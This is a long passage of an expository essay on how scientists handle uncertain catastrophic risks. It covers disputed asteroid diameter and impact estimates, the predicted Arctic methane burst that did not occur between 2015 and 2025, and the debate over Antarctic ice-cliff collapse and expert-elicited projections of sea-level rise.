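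The team replied in *Response to "An empirical examination of WISE/NEOWISE asteroid analysis and results"* (2018). It admitted to minor clerical errors that had made some tables inconsistent, but rejected Myhrvold's main claims. It said that his method of comparing sets of diameters was faulty and exaggerated the differences, and that the team's own model worked well when used properly. It also complained that his latest paper gave fitted results for only two of the 150,000 objects and did not test them against diameters measured in other ways. His 2016 manuscript had included such comparisons. In *Response to Wright et al. 2018* (2018), Myhrvold repeated the charge about the 117 diameters, but also said that the NEOWISE results had enormous potential scientific value.

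If Myhrvold's count is right, "clerical errors" is too mild a description, because the copied values were where a reader would look for evidence of accuracy. The other diameters are not necessarily badly wrong, and the dispute casts little doubt on the number of large asteroids. The National Research Council based its figure of 940 on brightness and re-detections before WISE had produced any diameters, and that figure differs from the NEOWISE one by only about 4%.

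Myhrvold, an outsider, could find the copied diameters because both sets of numbers were public. Checking the model was harder. He had to build his own, and the NEOWISE team then objected that he had published too little of its output for anyone to judge it. The objection was fair, but it applied equally to the team's own work. The orbit teams in Pisa and at JPL had avoided this problem by checking their results against each other. A complete second set of diameters, published with the code that produced it, would have tested NEOWISE better than another exchange of papers.

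### Chelyabinsk and the small impactors

On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people, many by flying glass. *The frequency of window damage caused by bolide airbursts* (2018) calls the event the first recorded impact to break windows across an urban area. Later in 2013 the astronomer Peter Brown and colleagues examined decades of airburst records and inferred that objects tens of metres across hit the Earth up to ten times as often as telescope counts implied.

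Airburst records give a direct count of impacts. *Small Near-Earth Asteroids as a Source of Meteorites* (2015) compares several such records, including low-frequency sound picked up by an American military network, photographs of fireballs, and flashes on the Moon. These records need no assumptions about orbits, but large airbursts are so rare that one or two can change the estimated rate considerably. In the other method, astronomers use telescopes to count asteroids in space, then multiply by the average chance of impact, as they do for large asteroids.

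According to *Decameter-sized Earth impactors* (2025), several independent telescope estimates from 2021 to 2023 still had an asteroid of roughly ten metres hitting the Earth once every 20 to 40 years, while fireball records gave a rate about ten times higher. Telescope surveys miss many small asteroids, which are visible only when they are close and then move so fast that their light smears into a faint streak. Better population models have so far not closed the gap, although the obvious explanation seemed to be that astronomers had not corrected enough for the asteroids they missed.

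One unproven explanation is that both counts are right. If a planet's gravity tore apart a larger asteroid during a close pass, the fragments could end up on orbits unusually likely to meet the Earth. These fragments would account for a large share of impacts despite being a small share of all asteroids. The mistake would then be in the average chance of impact, which assumes that impactors have much the same orbits as other asteroids. This would be a case of structural uncertainty, and finding more small asteroids would not remove it unless astronomers also studied how their orbits were related.

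Scientists are similarly unsure how much damage small asteroids do. The explosion over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908 flattened some 2,000 square kilometres of forest, and scientists long put its energy at 10 to 20 megatons. Later simulations by Mark Boslough and David Crawford suggested that 3 to 5 megatons could have been enough, because an airburst carries its energy downwards. The National Research Council notes that, if so, such events would occur every few hundred years instead of every 2,000.

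A tenfold disagreement about how often small asteroids hit is serious when estimating the risk to a city, but it hardly changes the risk to civilization. Morrison and colleagues attributed tens of deaths a year to Tunguska-sized impacts and thousands to global catastrophes. The disputed rate for small objects also doesn't apply to asteroids a kilometre wide, which astronomers can count much more reliably.

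### How large an asteroid would cause a global catastrophe

The share of humanity killed is the factor nobody has tested. The blast from an impact at the threshold, a million megatons, would kill only about 20 million people on average, and less than 1% of the Earth's surface would be in its range. The other deaths would come from hunger. Fine dust thrown into the stratosphere would block sunlight, and smoke from fires started by falling debris might block more. If temperatures dropped by a few degrees for many months, harvests would fail around the world, and few countries store enough food for a year.

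Morrison and colleagues took their dust calculations from work led by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon. An impact of 100,000 megatons would have effects like those of a very large volcanic eruption, such as Tambora in 1815, with crop losses across at least one region. After an impact of a million megatons, from an asteroid about 2 km across, less than 1% of sunlight would get through the dust and much of the world would freeze. Toon and his colleagues called the range between these energies a grey area, and it includes the threshold of 500,000 megatons.

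Natural analogues do not help much in estimating how much energy an impact needs to start damaging the climate. The Tambora eruption is at the bottom of the uncertain range, and volcanic particles are not the same as impact dust. The asteroid that probably killed off the dinosaurs was about 10 km across and released at least a hundred times as much energy as the top of that range. It is good evidence that an impact can wreck the climate, but it was too large to help much in locating the threshold.

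The National Research Council wrote in 2010 that there were only very crude estimates of the threshold, and that there might not be a definite one. The effects probably depend on the season and on whether the asteroid hits land, sea or ice. Toon's group had suggested in 1997 that asteroids of 2 to 3 km might do global damage, and later risk studies used 1.5 km to be cautious. The assumed death toll also changed, from more than a quarter of humanity at the threshold in the 1993 estimate to 10% in the 2010 report, whose curve rises to everyone at 10 km. Neither estimate is based on observations. We could not predict how many people would starve even with a perfect forecast of the cooling, because that also depends on food stores, trade and whether governments keep functioning. Morrison and colleagues admitted that it is very difficult to estimate how well societies would hold up.

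The death toll from tsunamis was also a guess. The 1993 estimate was that waves from large ocean impacts would kill perhaps hundreds of people a year on average. Other researchers pointed to a 1968 American study of whether nuclear explosions at sea could make waves that destroyed submarines near the coast. The study found that the waves would mostly break far offshore, on the continental shelf. The geophysicist Jay Melosh argued that impact waves would do the same and cause little damage. Later calculations confirmed that the waves would break, but showed that some water would still run up on land. The 2010 committee left the question open.

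The frequency of catastrophes depends heavily on the threshold. By the committee's figures, asteroids of at least 600 metres hit about every 200,000 years, and those of at least 5 km every 30 million years, or 150 times less often. In 1993 this difference accounted for most of the uncertainty in the lifetime risk. It matters less now because the formula multiplies the death toll by the chance of an impact, and astronomers have shown that nearly all the largest asteroids will miss. If the threshold is 2 km, they have ruled out almost all the asteroid risk without learning how many people such an impact would kill. If it is 600 metres, some of the asteroids that could cause a catastrophe are smaller than the ones Congress told NASA to look for in 1998, and the catalogue of these smaller asteroids is less complete.

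## The predicted burst of methane from the Arctic seabed

Over 20 years, a tonne of methane warms the climate about 84 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. A lot of methane lies under the shallow sea north of Siberia. In 2008, a team that had found it leaking into the air warned that 50 billion tonnes could escape abruptly. The atmosphere contains about 5 billion tonnes of methane. Researchers can test the warning by measuring today's leak, calculating how fast the seabed warms and checking whether past warming released the gas. One version of the scenario placed the release between 2015 and 2025, a period that has now passed.

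### Frozen gas under a shallow sea

Methane hydrate is an ice-like solid in which cages of water molecules hold methane. A cubic metre holds up to 180 cubic metres of gas. It is stable only when cold and under pressure. In their review *The interaction of climate change and methane hydrates*, Ruppel and Kessler (2017) estimate that about 99% of methane hydrate is in sediments under deep water. Most of the rest is in or beneath permafrost, ground that stays frozen all year.

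During the last ice age, the sea was up to 125 metres lower, and the East Siberian Arctic Shelf, which covers more than 2 million square kilometres, was frozen land. The sea then flooded it with water 10 to 15°C warmer than the average air temperature had been, and the permafrost beneath it has been thawing ever since. Most of the shelf is only about 50 metres deep.

In the proposed catastrophe, permafrost beneath the seabed traps methane as hydrate and free gas. Warming thaws holes in the permafrost, called taliks, and breaks down the hydrate. The gas rises through the taliks, and much of it reaches the air before dissolving because the water is shallow. The methane then warms the climate, which thaws more permafrost. If this feedback were strong enough, the shelf would have a tipping point.

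### The leak and the 50 billion tonnes

Natalia Shakhova and Igor Semiletov led research cruises over the shelf every year from 2003 to 2008. Their university, the University of Alaska Fairbanks (2010), announced that more than half of the surface water they sampled had over eight times the normal level of methane. They also found more than 100 hotspots and gas trapped under the winter ice. Perkins reported in Science News that the pair estimated the leak at nearly 8 million tonnes a year, more than earlier estimates for all the world's oceans but about 2% of the 440 million tonnes that enter the air from all sources. Shakhova told him that nobody knew how long the gas had been bubbling up. Without an earlier measurement, the team could not tell whether the leak was growing.

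The much larger figure came from an estimate of the gas in the ground. In *Anomalies of methane in the atmosphere over the East Siberian shelf*, Shakhova, Semiletov and colleagues (2008) estimated that the Siberian shelf holds at least 540 billion tonnes of hydrate, and that fault zones make up at least 1 to 2% of the shelf and taliks (unfrozen ground within permafrost) 5 to 10%. They called up to 50 billion tonnes "highly possible for abrupt release at any time", enough to raise the methane in the atmosphere about twelvefold. They don't show how they got 50 billion, but it is about 9% of 540 billion, so it may be the share of the hydrate that lies beneath fault zones and taliks. If so, it is an estimate of how much gas has a way out, and gives no reason to expect a quick release.

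Ruppel and Kessler think there is much less hydrate than the prediction assumed. They estimate that all northern permafrost, on land and under the sea, holds about 27 billion tonnes of methane in hydrate, roughly half the amount predicted to escape from this one shelf. Hydrate is hard to tell from ordinary ice without drilling, so neither figure is based on good measurements.

### The $60 trillion scenario

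In July 2013 Gail Whiteman, Chris Hope and Peter Wadhams estimated the economic cost of the burst in *Vast costs of Arctic change*, a comment in Nature. They assumed that 50 billion tonnes of methane would enter the atmosphere between 2015 and 2025, and calculated the cost with PAGE09, Hope's economic model of climate damage. The average over 10,000 runs was $60 trillion, not far below the value of the world economy in 2012. Hope said in *Cost of Arctic methane release could be 'size of global economy'* (2013) that the release would bring the date when warming passes 2°C forward by 15 to 35 years.

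The runs estimated a range of costs if the methane were released, but not the probability of a release, as Roberts (2013) pointed out in *How likely is a huge Arctic methane pulse?* for the website Carbon Brief. If the probability were 1%, for example, the expected cost would be $600 billion. The runs also assumed the release dates. Whiteman and her co-authors tried later, slower and smaller releases too, and found that halving the methane would roughly halve the cost, while spreading the release over 30 years would hardly change it.

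But they called the release itself likely, citing Shakhova's team. Dirk Notz and two other German scientists objected in a letter to Nature, printed in full in the Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry's *No evidence for imminent large methane release* (2013). They pointed out that Shakhova's team had written in the cited 2010 paper that nobody could yet assess the probability of such a release. They also noted that the scenario required a tenfold increase in global methane emissions and an almost thousandfold increase in emissions from the shelf.

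Wadhams, an ocean physicist at Cambridge, replied that most of his critics did not know the Arctic seabed. He said in *Arctic methane catastrophe scenario is based on new empirical observations* (The Ecologist) that people should trust "those who know about a subject", meaning the researchers who had worked on the shelf. This was a weak defence of the word "likely", because those researchers had declined to give a probability.

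### How fast heat reaches the hydrate

The hydrate under Arctic permafrost should start about 200 metres down, because nearer the surface the pressure is too low. Heat from the seabed has to reach it through sediment, and the time this takes grows with the square of the depth:

time ≈ depth² / thermal diffusivity

Thermal diffusivity measures how quickly heat spreads through a material. In one calculation, Ruppel and Kessler use a value for marine sediment that works out at about 9.5 square metres a year. The time heat takes to reach a given depth is roughly the depth squared divided by the diffusivity, which for hydrate 200 metres down is 40,000 divided by 9.5, or about 4,200 years. This estimate is rough, because some warmth arrives earlier and melting ice along the way absorbs heat, but it agrees with their conclusion that the delay is hundreds or thousands of years. Hydrate also absorbs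 heat as it breaks down, so the breakdown slows unless more heat keeps arriving.

Wadhams told Roberts that the frozen layer might be only 20 metres thick. At that thickness the same formula gives about 40 years, so the dispute depends largely on how thick the layer is. He also suggested why the seabed might warm faster than before. Floating ice used to keep the summer water near 0°C, because any extra heat went into melting it. With the ice gone, the sun could warm the surface by up to 7°C, and waves could mix this heat down to the bottom.

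This could well speed up thawing in the top few metres. But a burst of hydrate gas would require hydrate near the surface, and Ruppel and Kessler could not see how it would have formed there. Shallow hydrate usually needs the weight of an ice sheet to form, and this shelf had no ice sheet at the height of the last ice age. Evidence of shallow hydrate would greatly strengthen Wadhams's case, but Ruppel and Kessler considered the existing evidence controversial.

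Shakhova's team later measured the thaw by redrilling sites near the shore that others had drilled about 30 years earlier. In *Current rates and mechanisms of subsea permafrost degradation* they reported that the top of the frozen layer had sunk by about 14 centimetres a year, and presented this as evidence against the view that the permafrost would hold for millennia. That rate is fast for permafrost, but it amounts to only 1.4 metres in a decade, and at that rate the thaw would take about 1,400 years to reach 200 metres down.

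### What happens to the gas on its way up

Methane that escapes from hydrate still has to pass through sediment and water to reach the air. Worldwide, microbes just below the seabed consume 80 to 90% of the methane that reaches them, though at some vigorous seeps they consume only about 20%. Rising bubbles then lose methane to the water, where other microbes can consume it. A bubble released at a depth of 50 metres would have to be 14 millimetres across for half its methane to reach the air, which is much larger than the bubbles researchers have measured at seeps.

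This objection is strong for hydrate in deep water and weaker for the Siberian shelf. Thornton, Prytherch and colleagues (2020), in *Shipborne eddy covariance observations of methane fluxes constrain Arctic sea emissions*, calculate that a bubble 7.5 millimetres across would carry about 65% of its methane to the air if released 15 metres down, but only about 20% if released at the average depth of the Laptev and East Siberian seas. Nearly all of it would reach the air from less than 5 metres down, but water that shallow covers only about 3% of the shelf. Shakhova's team also argued that storms can stir dissolved methane into the air before microbes consume it. A rapid release could also overwhelm the microbes, so losses in the water would reduce a burst but don't rule one out.

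### Later ship surveys

By 2014 Shakhova's team had raised its estimate of the leak to 17 million tonnes a year. That summer a Swedish-led expedition on the icebreaker Oden measured methane continuously in the surface water and the air above it. Thornton, Geibel and colleagues (2016), in *Methane fluxes from the sea to the atmosphere across the Siberian shelf*, calculated how much gas was passing from the water into the air. They concluded that this flow alone explained the extra methane in the air, and that bubbles mattered only in a few places. They estimated that the shelf emitted a total of 2.9 million tonnes a year.

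One objection was that their method left out bubbles that burst at the surface. The 2020 paper answered it with data from the same voyage. Instruments on the ship had recorded the air's upward and downward gusts and the methane each carried, which gives the total leaving the sea, including from bubbles. The measured total was 1.5 million tonnes a year, and emissions too faint to detect could have doubled that to about 3 million. One patch of about 100 square metres gave off over 600 milligrams per square metre a day, some 400 times the shelf average, but such patches were too small to affect the total much.

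The Oden did not sample water shallower than 35 metres, where much of Shakhova's evidence came from. When Thornton and colleagues applied rates from earlier surveys to these shallows, and allowed for losses from bubbles, they estimated about 3 million tonnes a year from there alone, so the true total could be somewhat higher than their headline figure. They argue that 17 million tonnes is too high, partly because it would be about three quarters of all the Arctic methane that researchers infer from air measurements.

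The 2013 scenario assumed that the seabed would release 5 billion tonnes of methane a year, about 300 times the highest estimate of the leak. The surveys corrected estimates of how much the shelf was already emitting, and air measurements showed no recent increase in Arctic emissions, but neither could establish how much methane a warmer shelf would release.

### Methane in ancient ice

Bubbles in polar ice preserve air from earlier warm periods, so they can show how atmospheric methane changed when the climate warmed in the past. About 11,600 years ago the climate warmed abruptly and atmospheric methane rose by about 50%. Living things take up radiocarbon, a radioactive form of carbon, and half of it decays every 5,700 years or so. Methane from ancient hydrate therefore has almost none left, while wetland methane has plenty, so measuring radiocarbon in the trapped air can show whether the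 extra methane was old.

Vasilii Petrenko and colleagues needed about a tonne of Antarctic ice for each measurement. In 2017 they reported in Nature that old stores, including hydrate and permafrost, had supplied at most 19% of the rise in methane. Michael Dyonisius and colleagues extended the record in Science in 2020 and found that these stores had released less than 19 million tonnes a year as the last ice age ended. Years earlier, in *Methane from the East Siberian Arctic shelf*, Petrenko and Etheridge had complained that Shakhova's team cited an earlier study of theirs for claims it did not support.

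The analogue is imperfect, because much of the shelf was still dry land 11,600 years ago. Nafeez Ahmed raised a similar objection in The Ecologist when the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt argued that ice cores contain no sign of methane bursts in past warm periods. Ahmed also pointed out that gas spreads through snow before the ice seals it, which can blur a short spike. But a twelvefold spike would be hard to erase completely. The ice cores are good evidence that rapid warming did not empty the world's hydrates, but weaker evidence about how the Siberian shelf would respond to a climate warmer than any since it flooded.

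### Where most specialists ended up

Ruppel and Kessler concluded that hydrate is probably breaking down in some places, but that there is no conclusive proof that any of its methane is reaching the atmosphere. They also found a mistake in most IPCC reports since 1990, which had listed hydrate as a source of roughly 5 million tonnes of methane a year. They traced the citations for that figure and found only assumptions, with no measurements. In its 2021 Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC judged it "very unlikely", its term for a chance below 10%, that methane from hydrate would noticeably change the course of emissions this century.

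Thawing permafrost on land is a separate and better supported danger. *Fact-Check* (2019), from climatetippingpoints.info, estimates that this thawing would add about 0.2°C of warming by 2100 if countries keep to the Paris climate agreement, and 0.5°C or more if emissions are very high.

Shakhova's team still expected the leak to grow. In *The East Siberian Arctic Shelf* they reported that far more methane escaped where the permafrost had largely thawed than where it was still frozen, and suggested that further thawing could significantly increase emissions. *Source apportionment of methane escaping the subsea permafrost system* gives this view some support. Its isotope measurements indicate that most of the methane over the outer shelf comes from a deep pool of gas formed by heat underground.

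If so, calculations of how slowly hydrate warms may miss part of the process, because gas that is already free can escape wherever it finds an opening. This structural uncertainty makes a growing leak more plausible than hydrate models alone would suggest. It gives less support to the idea of a sudden burst. The permafrost under the outer shelf has been flooded longest and is probably patchy or mostly gone, yet measurements from the Oden showed only a modest leak from water deeper than 35 metres.

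### What happened between 2015 and 2025

The assumed release would have been obvious within a year, because 5 billion tonnes would have roughly doubled the methane in the atmosphere. The actual concentration was about 1,830 parts per billion when Ruppel and Kessler wrote their 2016 review. It averaged 1,936 in 2025, according to IGCC (2026), an annual update of climate indicators. That is a rise of about 6%, or 0.3 billion tonnes of methane.

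The scenario did not happen, but Whiteman, Hope and Wadhams had predicted only that the gas would probably come out, and chose the dates to calculate a cost. The announcement from Cambridge Judge Business School, where Hope worked, also described a steady release "over the next 30 years". That would be about 1.7 billion tonnes a year, or three times current methane emissions from all sources, and it has not begun either. The record does not rule out a burst at some later date, or disprove the 2008 claim that one was possible "at any time", because that claim is compatible with any number of decades without a burst.

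Isotopes give some evidence of where the extra methane did come from. The share of carbon-13, the heavier stable form of carbon, in atmospheric methane has fallen since about 2007. Microbes in wetlands, livestock and rubbish dumps produce methane with little carbon-13, while gas formed by heat underground usually has more. In January 2026 NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, described a study that attributes much of the shift to growing emissions from agriculture and waste. The study also found that the atmosphere has been removing methane faster, so emissions, including those from the energy industry, must have grown more than the concentration alone suggests.

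Carbon isotopes alone cannot rule out hydrate as a source of the recent rise in atmospheric methane, because microbes also made much of the methane in hydrate. But if the deep pool under the Siberian shelf had caused the rise, the share of carbon-13 in atmospheric methane should have gone up.

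## Whether Antarctic ice cliffs will collapse this century

Published projections of Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 range from zero to more than a metre. The highest ones depend on marine ice-cliff instability, a proposed chain reaction in which ice cliffs at the coast collapse and expose taller cliffs behind them. Nobody has seen this chain reaction happen. The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 metres, and if lost, it could take thousands of years to grow back.

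### Two kinds of runaway retreat

Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on rock hundreds or thousands of metres below sea level. Near the coast, the ice begins to float at a boundary called the grounding line, and the floating part is called an ice shelf. A shelf already floats, so losing it barely raises sea level. But shelves press against islands and the sides of bays, which slows the ice behind them.

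In marine ice-sheet instability, the better established process, the ice retreats by flowing into the sea. The bed under many glaciers slopes down inland, so the ice is thicker further back. When the grounding line, where the ice begins to float, retreats into this thicker ice, the ice flows faster and the line retreats further. Satellites have measured this kind of retreat in places with deep troughs. Between 1992 and 2025, the grounding line retreated 26 km at Thwaites Glacier and 33 km at neighbouring Pine Island Glacier, according to ICCI's *Rapid Grounding Line Retreat in Key Regions of Antarctica* (2026).

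Marine ice-cliff instability begins when a glacier loses its floating shelf, either because warm seawater melts the shelf from below or because meltwater and rain fill the cracks on top and force them open. The glacier then ends in a cliff. Roughly nine tenths of the ice is below the waterline, so ice 800 metres thick makes a cliff about 90 metres high. At around that height, the cliff collapses under its own weight. If the ice behind it is thicker, the next cliff is taller and collapses too. The glacier stops retreating only when a new shelf forms or the ice reaches shallower ground.

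### Why ancient sea levels suggested a missing process

DeConto and Pollard (2016), in *Contribution of Antarctica to past and future sea-level rise*, added ice-cliff collapse to their ice-sheet model because the model could not reproduce past sea levels without it. About 125,000 years ago, in the last warm period before ours, the sea was 6 to 9 metres higher than today, and Antarctica must have contributed 3.6 to 7.4 metres of that. Earlier simulations, which included only the flow instability, produced about 1 metre. For the Pliocene, some three million years ago, they produced 7 metres from Antarctica, while some estimates of the total rise were between 10 and 30 metres.

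When the model included meltwater breaking up the ice shelves and cliffs collapsing, it produced 6 to 7.5 metres of sea-level rise for the more recent warm period and 11.3 metres for the Pliocene. DeConto and Pollard then used it to simulate the future. Under very high greenhouse gas emissions, the simulated West Antarctic ice sheet collapsed within 250 years. With warmer oceans but no melting from warmer air, the collapse took several thousand years.

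DeConto and Pollard's projection of Antarctic ice loss by 2100 depended on which estimate of Pliocene sea level they required their model to match. When they accepted only versions of the model that produced at least 10 metres of sea-level rise for the Pliocene, the average projection for 2100 was 105 cm. Lowering that threshold to 5 metres reduced the average to 64 cm. The paper became known for projecting "more than a metre" of rise, though DeConto and Pollard warned readers to treat its rates of ice loss as possible behaviour, not as predictions.

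### The same simulations, re-analysed

In *Revisiting Antarctic ice loss due to marine ice-cliff instability*, Edwards, Brandon and colleagues (2019) asked whether cliff collapse was needed to explain past ice loss. DeConto and Pollard had run 64 versions of their model, with four settings for each of three uncertain quantities: how fast the ocean melts the shelves, how easily meltwater breaks them, and how fast cliffs collapse. Edwards and colleagues used these runs to build an emulator, a statistical model that estimates what the full model would produce at untested settings. DeConto ran extra simulations for them.

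They then rejected every version that did not match both ancient periods and the satellite measurements from 1992 to 2017. Because no model is perfect, they allowed a margin of error for the model as well as for the data. About 55% of the versions with collapsing cliffs passed all three tests, and so did 51% of those without. Every version passed the Pliocene test, because estimates of sea level in that period are so uncertain that, with a fair margin added, they were compatible with all of the versions.

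Ancient sea levels had seemed to be the main evidence for the mechanism, and they turned out to give almost no reason to prefer it. They gave no reason to reject it either. The choice makes a large difference to projections for 2100, shown here for very high emissions:

| Projection of Antarctica's contribution by 2100 | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| DeConto and Pollard, Pliocene target of 10–20 m | 105 cm (mean) | 75–135 cm (one standard deviation either side) |
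| DeConto and Pollard, Pliocene target of 5–15 m | 64 cm (mean) | 15–113 cm (one standard deviation either side) |
| Edwards and colleagues, with collapsing cliffs | 79 cm (median) | 20–157 cm (90% interval) |
| Edwards and colleagues, without collapsing cliffs | 21 cm (median) | 9–39 cm (90% interval) |

With collapsing cliffs, the most likely value was 45 cm, well below the median, because a long tail of high values pulls the median up. An earlier study had assumed that the 2016 results followed a symmetrical bell curve, and put the chance of more than a metre at 65%. Edwards and colleagues put it at 36%, but this holds only if the mechanism is real and works as the 2016 model describes. Someone who gives that a one in ten chance would put the overall probability at about 4%, since more than a metre is practically impossible without collapsing cliffs.

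The re-analysis also had the same faults as the original model. It could not test collapse rates above 5 km a year, the highest DeConto and Pollard had tried. Edwards and colleagues also doubted the original model's projections of meltwater on the ice shelves, the first step towards cliff collapse. In other models, several times less meltwater forms on some shelves by 2100, and only the shelves along the Antarctic Peninsula become vulnerable this century.

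In 2021, DeConto, Pollard and colleagues published a new projection that still included cliff collapse but lowered Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions to about 35 cm. The projected contribution by 2300 was 9 metres. The 2100 figure is within the range that Edwards and colleagues had calculated without cliff collapse. The two sides' projections for this century had largely converged, although they still disagreed about the physics.

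### How fast a cliff collapses

"Everyone agrees that cliff failure is real," the glaciologist Mathieu Morlighem says in Dartmouth's *Study Finds Highest Prediction of Sea-Level Rise Unlikely* (2024). Researchers disagree about how fast it happens and whether it keeps going.

Ice can shatter, but it can also flow if the load on it changes slowly. Fiona Clerc and two colleagues simulated a cliff losing its supporting shelf at different speeds. They found that a 90-metre cliff would suddenly shatter only if the shelf vanished within hours, and would slump if the loss took days or weeks (EarthSky, *Ice cliffs in Antarctica might not contribute to extreme sea-level rise*, 2019). The Larsen B shelf took two weeks to collapse in 2002, which was among the fastest collapses on record.

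Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability*, tested the mechanism at Thwaites Glacier, where it starts in simulations of the whole ice sheet. They replaced the 2016 rule for how fast cliffs break with one based on detailed simulations of cracking ice. Under the new rule, cliffs up to 135 metres are stable, but taller ones collapse faster and faster. Morlighem and colleagues put this rule into three ice-sheet models and removed the whole ice shelf at once. In all three, the front of the glacier stayed roughly where it was for 100 years.

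A second experiment forced the grounding line back by 1 km a year for 50 years, into a deeper basin, and then removed the shelf. The cliffs were now taller than 135 metres over large areas, but they retreated only slightly, for a couple of years, and then stopped. Without the shelf, the ice sped up, by as much as 3 km a year in the first experiment, and replaced what broke off. The faster flow also stretched the ice, thinning it by 100 metres or more a year, which lowered the cliffs. Cliffs would have had to break about 25 times faster to start an unstoppable retreat.

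Morlighem and colleagues chose mostly pessimistic settings. They also left out fallen icebergs, which can jam against the sea floor and brace the cliff, as the University of Michigan (2021) reported of an earlier study. But they acknowledge that their threshold of 135 metres, below which cliffs never fail in their models, was optimistic, because the simulations behind it probably make cliffs too strong.

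### Measurements of real cliffs

In *Empirical constraints on ice-cliff calving*, Needell, Walker and Bassis (2025) checked that assumption with 15,015 laser measurements of cliff heights around Antarctica and Greenland. Cliffs near 100 metres are rare, and the tallest was 128 metres. Sixteen glaciers had cliffs above 90 metres. Four of those retreated during the survey and had enough repeat measurements for the team to work out how fast they were breaking.

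Cliffs of about 100 metres were losing ice more than three times as fast as the 2016 rule predicts. The newer rule was further off, since it predicts the measured rates only for cliffs nearly twice as tall. The glaciers started breaking without the collapse of a large ice shelf, but none went into runaway retreat. SciTechDaily's *Something Unexpected Is Happening to Antarctica's Collapsing Ice Cliffs* (2026), published after the study appeared in Science, quotes Needell calling the retreat "short-lived".

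Her team's explanation is that a cliff's height depends on a race between two processes:

change in ice thickness at the cliff = (breaking rate × how steeply the ice thickens inland) − (stretching rate × thickness)

Suppose a glacier loses 3 km of ice a year from its front, and the ice thickens by 20 metres for every kilometre inland. Each year's retreat then exposes ice 60 metres thicker. But if the ice at the front is 900 metres thick and stretches by 10% a year, the stretching thins it by 90 metres. The front gets 30 metres thinner overall, so the cliff shrinks and the collapse stops. If the ice thickened by 40 metres per kilometre, the cliff would grow instead. The tallest cliffs in the survey all had gently thickening ice behind them, but Needell and colleagues see no reason why cliffs elsewhere could not form in front of ice that thickens faster.

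These measurements support the case against runaway collapse at Thwaites in one respect, because a threefold error in the breaking rate is much smaller than the factor of 25 that Morlighem and colleagues needed to produce a collapse. But the measurements also weaken that case, because the factor of 25 multiplies a rule that gives zero for every cliff below 135 metres, and real cliffs of 100 metres do break. Researchers should repeat the Thwaites experiment with the measured rates.

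Sun and Gudmundsson (2026), in *The potential of Marine Ice Cliff Instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited*, came close to doing this. They put the 2016 rule that cliffs start to fail at 80 metres into a much more detailed model of the glaciers in the Thwaites region. They found that results were reliable only with a grid finer than 2 km, whereas DeConto and Pollard had used 10 km. Tall cliffs on fast glaciers retreated at first but soon sank and recovered. The rule also produced retreat on slow-moving ice with cliffs above 80 metres, where none is happening today. This counts against the rule, although measured breaking rates are still higher than the ones it uses.

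The three studies are not fully independent. Hilmar Gudmundsson worked on both sets of Thwaites simulations, and Jeremy Bassis worked on the first set and on the survey. Still, the studies used different methods, and all three found that the ice thins as it speeds up, which restrains cliff collapse.

Thwaites may lose a lot of ice without any cliff collapse. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration reports that the glacier's last floating shelf is breaking up as cracks widen. In October, UC Irvine (2026) announced a model in which warm seawater reaches further under the glacier than in earlier models. This doubles the glacier's projected contribution to sea-level rise by 2100, but only to 3 cm at most. DeConto also remains worried about the longer term. He co-authored *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets* (Stokes, Bamber and colleagues, 2025), which reports that ice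 loss from Greenland and Antarctica has quadrupled since the 1990s.

### Asking 22 experts

Coastal planners needed estimates of sea-level rise before glaciologists could settle the physics. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published an expert elicitation in which 22 specialists estimated how much Greenland and Antarctica would add to sea level. For each quantity, the experts gave a middle estimate and a range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value.

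Bamber's team combined the experts' answers using a method devised by the mathematician Roger Cooke, a co-author. The experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers know. Each expert's weight is the product of two scores, one for calibration, meaning that the truth falls inside the expert's ranges about as often as it should, and one for giving narrow, informative ranges.

Suppose three experts answer 20 test questions with equally narrow ranges. The true value should fall inside a well-calibrated expert's range about 18 times. It does so 18 times for Ana, 16 for Ben and 12 for Carl, and each expert's misses are split evenly between too high and too low. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The score is 1 for Ana, 0.62 for Ben and 0.006 for Carl. Dividing each score by the total gives weights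 of about 61.5%, 38% and 0.4%.

Suppose Ana puts the chance that the ice sheets will raise sea level by more than a metre at 5%, Ben at 20% and Carl at 50%. The simple average is 25%, but the weighted average is about 11% because Carl's estimate gets very little weight. The method penalizes overconfidence heavily, so a few test questions can determine whose estimates count.

For a world 5°C warmer by 2100, the experts' combined median estimate was 51 cm of sea-level rise from the ice sheets, with a one in twenty chance of more than 178 cm. Including mountain glaciers and the expansion of warming water raises that one-in-twenty figure above 2 metres. For 2°C of warming, the median estimate for the ice sheets was 26 cm, with a one in twenty chance of more than 81 cm.

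Critics of Cooke's method have the same doubt about test questions that Beard and colleagues had about short-range forecasts. An expert may give sensible ranges for things glaciologists have already measured and still have no idea how an ice sheet will behave in a climate nobody has observed. The usual defence is that the test measures whether experts know the limits of their knowledge, which could well be a lasting habit. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke used dozens of past studies to show that weighting experts by their performance on some test questions usually improved the combined answers to the others. This is decent evidence that calibration persists from one test question to the next, but it can't show that calibration extends to forecasts for 2100.

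Another problem is that the experts gave their estimates in 2018, after the projection of more than a metre but before the re-analysis and the lower 2021 projection. The upper tail of their estimates may therefore be high partly because of the earlier projection, which the researchers who made it later lowered.

### The IPCC's separate storyline

The IPCC had to give governments a range in its 2021 Sixth Assessment Report while this dispute was still open. It estimated that sea level would likely rise 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, where "likely" means a chance of at least two in three. The IPCC left ice-cliff instability out of this range because it included only processes in which it had at least medium confidence.

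In its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC presented ice-cliff collapse separately from its main projections, as a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline". It could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 or 5 metres by 2150 under very high emissions. It based the storyline on both the 2021 ice-cliff projection and Bamber's expert elicitation, and drew it as a dashed line above the main range on the same chart.

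The IPCC could publish its report without settling the dispute. Averaging the disputed process into the main range would have meant giving it a weight that no evidence supported. If the report had left the process out, a city planning a flood barrier might have taken 1.01 metres, the top of the likely range, as the worst case. That would have been a mistake even without collapsing cliffs, because a likely range leaves up to a one in three chance of an outcome outside it.

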